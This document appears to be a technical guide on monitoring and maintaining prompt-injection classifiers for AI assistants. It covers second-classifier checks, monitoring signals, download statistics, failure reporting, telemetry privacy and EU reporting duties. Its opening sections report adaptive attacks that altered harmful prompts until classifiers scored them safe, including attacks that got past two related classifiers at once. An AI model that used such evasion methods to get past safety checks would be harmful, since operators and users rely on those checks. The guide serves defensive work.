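A second classifier can catch attacks that the first confidently scores as safe, if it makes different mistakes. In this check, the plugin scores each input with both classifiers and reports large differences. Leong used an automated search to alter 100 harmful prompts until a DeBERTa classifier scored them as safe. The search succeeded with 49, though two of those had scored as safe from the start. With Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier, the check flagged 37 of the 49 (75.5%). It flagged only 6 of 49 when Leong added random text of the same length instead, so the flags weren't just a response to gibberish.

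Text-Moderation, another classifier used as a second check, flagged 46 of the 49, even though it shares its architecture and much of its training data with the classifier under attack. A second classifier this similar can help when the attacker has fitted the prompt to one model's weights. But two classifiers with the same training data will probably both miss a new kind of attack. Pairing Protect AI's second model with the *Agent Guard Plugins* classifier built on its weights would therefore be a poor choice.

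Leong set the threshold for disagreement so that 5% of clean inputs exceeded it. For an assistant that reads 2,000 texts a day, this would mean 100 false reports a day. A general-purpose model, GPT-4o-mini, did better as the second classifier. It flagged 41 of the 49 evasions and 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts, and cost about 3 cents per 1,000 calls.

If those rates held for a million texts containing 10 missed attacks, reviewers would read about 7,000 disagreements and find eight of the attacks. If they read 7,000 texts at random instead, they would find 0.07 on average, so the check would help them find over 100 times as many missed attacks per hour.

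The benefit would probably be smaller for real assistants. Leong's attacks were openly harmful requests with extra text at the end, and the general-purpose models detected the request whatever the ending. A hidden comment with an instruction to summarise the chat contains no such request. In Liu's tests on tool outputs, general-purpose judges caught fewer injections than the best small classifiers. GPT-4o-mini also caught only 31 of the 49 attacks in Spanish, and an operator who uses it must send every text to another company.

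The check flags only prompts on which the two classifiers disagree, so it doesn't flag attacks that both recognise. In a test with two general-purpose models that both judged most of the attacks harmful, it flagged 1 of 50. This does no harm if the first classifier blocks what it recognises, but it means that the number of disagreements can't be used to count attacks. The check also flags nothing when both classifiers are wrong. When Leong's search targeted two related classifiers at once, it got past both with 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally recognised.

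### Signals and responses

The intervals below are reasonable starting points for an assistant that reads about 2,000 texts a day. An assistant that can make payments needs more frequent checks.

| Signal | Detects | Misses | How often | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of texts scanned, and share of each text | Broken hooks, cut-off text | A wrong or weakened model | Continuously | Restrict payments and outgoing messages until the hook or window works again |
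| Timeouts, load errors and answers without a valid score | A missing, slow or misread model | Valid scores that are wrong | Continuously | Fix the fault; roll back if it followed an update |
| Known-attack probes | Total failures, changes in the score of a known text | New attacks, occasional faults | At every start, after every update, and hourly | Stop risky actions; compare checksums and settings with the last working version |
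| Review of alarms | Rising false alarms, attacks under way | Every missed attack | Daily | Reset the threshold, or investigate the source of the attack |
| Overridden blocks | False alarms that bother users | Silent blocks; some are real attacks | Weekly | Read them, then correct the threshold or the text format |
| Inputs before suspicious tool calls | Misses that the model acted on | Attacks that failed or led to ordinary-looking actions | The same day | Contain the damage and search the log for the same text |
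| Score-drift alarm | Large changes in traffic or in the model | Rare attacks and confident misses | Daily | Run the probes, then label a sample from each source |
| Second-classifier check | Misses that the other classifier catches | Attacks that both miss | On all passed texts, with daily review | Read the disagreements; hold risky actions if several look alike |
| Random review of passed texts | Very common misses | Anything rarer than about 1 in 100, with 300 texts | Monthly | Find out how the attacks got through, and review more texts from that source |

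## How do failures get reported back to the publisher?

When an operator finds an attack that the classifier missed, the publisher usually learns of it only if the operator reports it. On the hub, the publisher can see how often software requests the model's files, but not the classifier's verdicts.

### What a publisher can learn from the hub

A model repository can hold many files, so the hub doesn't count every file it serves. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts each request for a file chosen to represent the model, normally `config.json`. This includes HEAD requests, which ask for information about a file without downloading it.

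The download count can be far higher or lower than the number of installations. If 1,000 assistants restart daily and check for a newer file each time, they add 30,000 to the count each month without any new installations. If a company downloads the classifier once and copies it to 1,000 machines, the count rises by only one. A plugin that fetches only the weights may not add to the count at all, according to the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*.

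Prompt Guard shows how misleading download counts can be. In June 2026, Meta's page for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model showed 147,935 downloads in a month. In September, the page for the outdated first version still showed about 4.5 million, a figure that also normally covers 30 days. It seems unlikely that 30 times as many people chose the worse model. A few automated systems that reload it constantly could produce much of the difference.

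Even the all-time download total can fall. A user reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the total for one Qwen model dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days. Hugging Face staff called this a known issue.

Publishers who pay can get more detail. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes daily counts for each repository and, on the most expensive plan, an optional log of individual requests. Each log entry gives a scrambled user or network identifier, a rough location and the requesting software, so a publisher could separate real downloads from checks and estimate the number of downloaders. The log doesn't record the revision, and the hub has no access to the classifier's threshold or results.

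Derived models can be more informative. Meta's page for the larger Prompt Guard 2 lists seven fine-tuned versions, three adapters, two quantized copies and 37 Spaces. A fine-tuned version often points to something the original does badly, such as a language or a type of document. For example, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection* keeps the end of a long document because some of the attacks it targets appear there. But its developer warns that it shares the original's weakness to adaptive attacks.

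Each repository also has a discussion page, but the publisher may not act on what people post there. In May 2025, a Meta employee proposed a correction to two lines of the first Prompt Guard's files (betodepaola, 2025, *Fixing tutorial links*), which was still unmerged in March 2026. Meta had already replaced that model, so this may be weak evidence of how it handles reports on the current one.

### Public posts, private reports and shared datasets

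Suppose a publisher needs 30 days to retrain and test a classifier, and an operator installs the new version 20 days later. If someone publicly posts a missed attack on the first day, others can use it against that operator for 50 days. If the finder reports it privately and publishes it when the fix is released, others have 20 days to use it. For an operator who never updates, private reporting only delays this copying by 30 days.

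Keeping a successful attack prompt secret is also risky, because other attackers may already know it and the publisher may not read a private report. A public warning lets operators restrict payments or outgoing messages immediately, and lets other publishers test their own classifiers. The usual compromise in software security is a private report with a deadline for publication. For a classifier, the publisher could also announce the type of attack and the affected revisions early, without releasing the prompt.

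False alarms rarely need this caution. Publishing a harmless sentence that a classifier flags gives attackers little help, and it saves other operators time. The same is true of most packaging mistakes, such as a wrong label map.

Adding missed attacks to a shared dataset helps many publishers, and the examples stay available if one of them stops work. But a public dataset gives attackers the prompts. If publishers train on it, it can no longer serve as an independent test, as happened when PIGuard was trained on part of BIPIA. Someone also has to check the submissions for poisoned examples.

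### How four publishers handle reports

Meta asks people to report Prompt Guard 2's weaknesses through its public PurpleLlama repository on GitHub, and promises to "look to incorporate improvements into future versions". It gives no deadline and doesn't mention a private way to report beside that link. The use policy for the first version had separate channels for model issues, risky output and security bugs, but a missed injection could reasonably be reported as either a model issue or a security bug. Reports can improve the model, though probably only in the next release. Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 partly on data from its own attempts to break earlier versions.

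Protect AI relied on a Slack group for failure reports. Its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* lists feedback from users of LLM Guard, the company's open-source scanning library, as one source of the attacks used in training. That route has probably closed, because Protect AI now belongs to Palo Alto Networks and the LLM Guard repository became read-only on 9 July 2026, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived* (Ben, 2026). Ben works for a competitor, but MintMCP, another vendor, gives the same date.

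SecureLayer7, which publishes the small PROMPTPurify detector, has the clearest reporting procedure. The promptpurify *Security policy* asks for private reports by email, promises an acknowledgement within two business days and sets a default disclosure period of 90 days. It accepts reports of missed attacks if a "plainly malicious prompt scores below the production threshold". It asks for a class of attack instead of a single example, which is sensible because a publisher who trains on one prompt may fix only that prompt. It is somewhat unclear which threshold counts, since SecureLayer7 lets operators choose their own.

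A publisher can also ask users to report failures. In DeshwalX's *I trained a Prompt Injection Classifier Using a 14M Parameter Discriminator*, the developer invited forum users to post missed attacks and false alarms, and one user replied with a long list. The classifier did well on a public English test, with an F1 of 0.990, but it gave "Ignore the previous draft and use the revised schedule" an attack score of about 1. One attack sentence scored anywhere from 0.011 to 0.674 depending on its position in a text of about 183 tokens. These tests were small and handwritten, but they gave the developer much more useful information than a download count. Attackers reading the thread could also use them to find the classifier's weaknesses.

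By contrast, Sheltron's model card lists no contact for reporting failures. The hub counted 41 downloads of the classifier in a month, so Sheltron may not have received many reports.

### What plugins send automatically

Publishers could use telemetry, data that software automatically sends to its maker, to learn about failures that nobody reports. But this data could include text from the private email and documents an assistant reads, which are often written by people who have never heard of the plugin.

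The documentation for *Agent Guard Plugins* does not describe any upload. The plugin's local log contains the inputs themselves, so an operator can look up a mistake and report it. The log also leaves a second copy of private text on the machine, where a thief could read it.

MoltGuard, an OpenClaw plugin, sends text to its maker's server, where a set of rules checks it for attacks. According to OpenGuardrails' *MoltGuard*, the plugin first replaces email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers, web addresses and likely passwords with placeholders, then sends the server the redacted text, tool names and timing information. People's names and travel dates aren't on that list of redacted items, so both could reach the server in the travel example. The document's claim that the server never receives personal information is therefore too strong.

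The rules also seem to have changed. An earlier document, thomaslwang's *MoltGuard Plugin Guide*, said that the plugin didn't send tool names and that the server didn't store text after analysis. It described a command for reporting missed attacks and false alarms, and told users that their feedback "helps improve detection quality". But according to the guide, the plugin saved this feedback in a local file and never sent it to any server, so users could report missed attacks without the publisher seeing the reports. The newer documentation doesn't list this command.

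Other services keep much more. According to NeuralTrust's *Data handling*, its hosted guard stores the text it checks, up to 1 MiB per request and for 365 days by default. It removes credentials but keeps names, email addresses and account numbers unless the customer sets a rule to mask them. Customers who host the guard themselves keep the records on their own systems.

| What the operator sends | Failures it can reveal | What it can't show | Privacy cost |
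|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text and score | Missed attacks and false alarms, once someone labels the text | Misses in texts that nobody reviews | Everything the assistant read |
| Redacted text and score | Most of the same failures | Errors caused by the parts removed | Names and context may remain |
| Scores, text lengths and revision | Drift, missing scores, changes after an update | Whether any verdict was correct | Low, though timing can show when someone works |
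| Daily totals of scans, flags and errors | Broken installations, sudden rises in flags | Missed attacks, or which texts caused the flags | Lowest |

Daily totals are more useful to a publisher than to one operator. If 500 operators each scan 2,000 texts a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 flags daily. A bad update that doubled the rate would add another 1,000, while the total would normally vary by only about 30 by chance. The publisher could notice the problem in a day, whereas one operator might need a week or two.

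Missed attacks don't show up in totals or in telemetry limited to flagged texts. PromptGuard, a small browser extension unrelated to Meta's model, sends flagged events to its server and includes the first 120 characters of text in some requests, according to its *Privacy Policy*. An attack that its local check doesn't flag would produce no such event.

A reasonable design sends totals only if the operator agrees, and sends text only when a person chooses to report it. Grafana Labs' monitoring plugins for coding assistants are similar. They send model names, tool names and timing by default, but send conversations only if users opt in.

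Before reporting a missed attack, the operator can replace names and delete unrelated sentences, then score the edited text again. If the classifier still misses the attack, the publisher can reproduce the failure without the private material. The report should also include the model revision, the threshold, the score and how the plugin cut the text.

### Is a missed prompt a software vulnerability?

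Publishers and databases disagree on how to classify missed attacks. SecureLayer7 treats a class of them as a security issue. Promptfoo, a company that makes tests for AI applications, lists Prompt Guard 2 in its vulnerability database because the model has low detection rates on indirect injections and attacks involving tools. Promptfoo attributes this to the model's design, in particular that it reads plain text without information about its source.

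llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* shows a narrower approach. llama.cpp is a program for running language models, and its developers don't count the topics in their guide to secure use as vulnerabilities of the program. Untrusted input is one of those topics. They still want private reports of other security flaws. The policy isn't about prompt classifiers, but a publisher could apply the same reasoning and leave operators responsible for what a model does with hostile text.

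Treating every missed prompt as a vulnerability would be unworkable. The larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 2.5% of attacks in Meta's own test, so a collection of 10,000 similar attacks would produce 250 vulnerability reports about a classifier that was performing as Meta had reported. A vulnerability record also normally names a version that fixes the problem, but a retrained classifier may catch most variants of an attack and still miss some.

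A better rule would classify failures by cause. Tampered weights, or a plugin that skips part of a page it is supposed to scan, are ordinary security flaws with a definite fix. A type of attack that reliably gets past the classifier should get a security notice, even though the fix may be partial. A single missed prompt is an error, and the prompt should be added to the next training or test set.

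### Reporting duties in the EU

From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, including those in products already on sale. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the publisher of a component.

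The duties depend on a person's or company's role:

- A company that sells an assistant with a classifier inside is a manufacturer, even if it got the classifier for free.
- A developer who shares open-source software without making money from it is generally outside the Act.
- An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use, without selling it, may be an "open-source software steward". Stewards have lighter duties, but must report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development.
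- An operator who only uses the assistant has no reporting duty as a manufacturer.

The Act broadly defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, but it doesn't settle whether a classifier's failure to catch an attack prompt qualifies. If an attacker used a missed prompt to steal data through a commercial assistant, its manufacturer would have good reason to treat the weakness as reportable. From December 2027, manufacturers must also tell whoever maintains a component when they find a vulnerability in it. Publishers could then receive reports they don't get today, provided somebody still maintains the classifier.

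### Abandoned classifiers

An abandoned classifier keeps producing scores, so nothing in the assistant shows that its publisher has stopped work on it. Download counts and recent edits don't show it either. The first Prompt Guard has millions of downloads, and Meta changed its repository in November 2025, seven months after releasing the replacement.

Better signs that a classifier is no longer maintained are a read-only code repository, a notice naming a successor, reports unanswered for months, and a feedback address that no longer works. The operator should check both the code and the model, which are often on different sites, because archiving a GitHub repository makes it read-only but doesn't add a warning to the model's Hugging Face page.

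Protect AI's LLM Guard library and its Hugging Face models are no longer maintained, and the library's last release was in May 2025, according to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*. Protect AI archived Rebuff, an earlier injection detector, that same month, according to Cankurt's *Rebuff*. Yet in July 2026, *llm fw*, a firewall for language models, still recommended Protect AI's second model as an upgrade for catching new attacks. People who use classifiers built on that model, such as astoreyai's, may never have heard of LLM Guard and so have no reason to notice that its maintenance stopped.

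Publishers can make it easier to see whether a model is still maintained. A copy of *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection* shows that Protect AI put a link to its second model at the top of the first model's card, and Hugging Face can display a similar banner. Both work only when there is a successor. A publisher who stops maintaining a model without replacing it should state on the model card that no fixes will follow, give the date, and stop inviting reports that nobody will read.

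Someone else may take over the code. *LLM Guard Rails*, a fork of LLM Guard, promises security patches and bug fixes. Those would keep the library running, but the new maintainers would also have to retrain the classifier to cover new attacks.

An operator doesn't have to remove an abandoned classifier immediately, since it will still catch the attacks it caught before. But new misses will go unfixed unless the operator retrains the model, which Protect AI's Apache licence allows, or switches to one whose publisher still answers reports.
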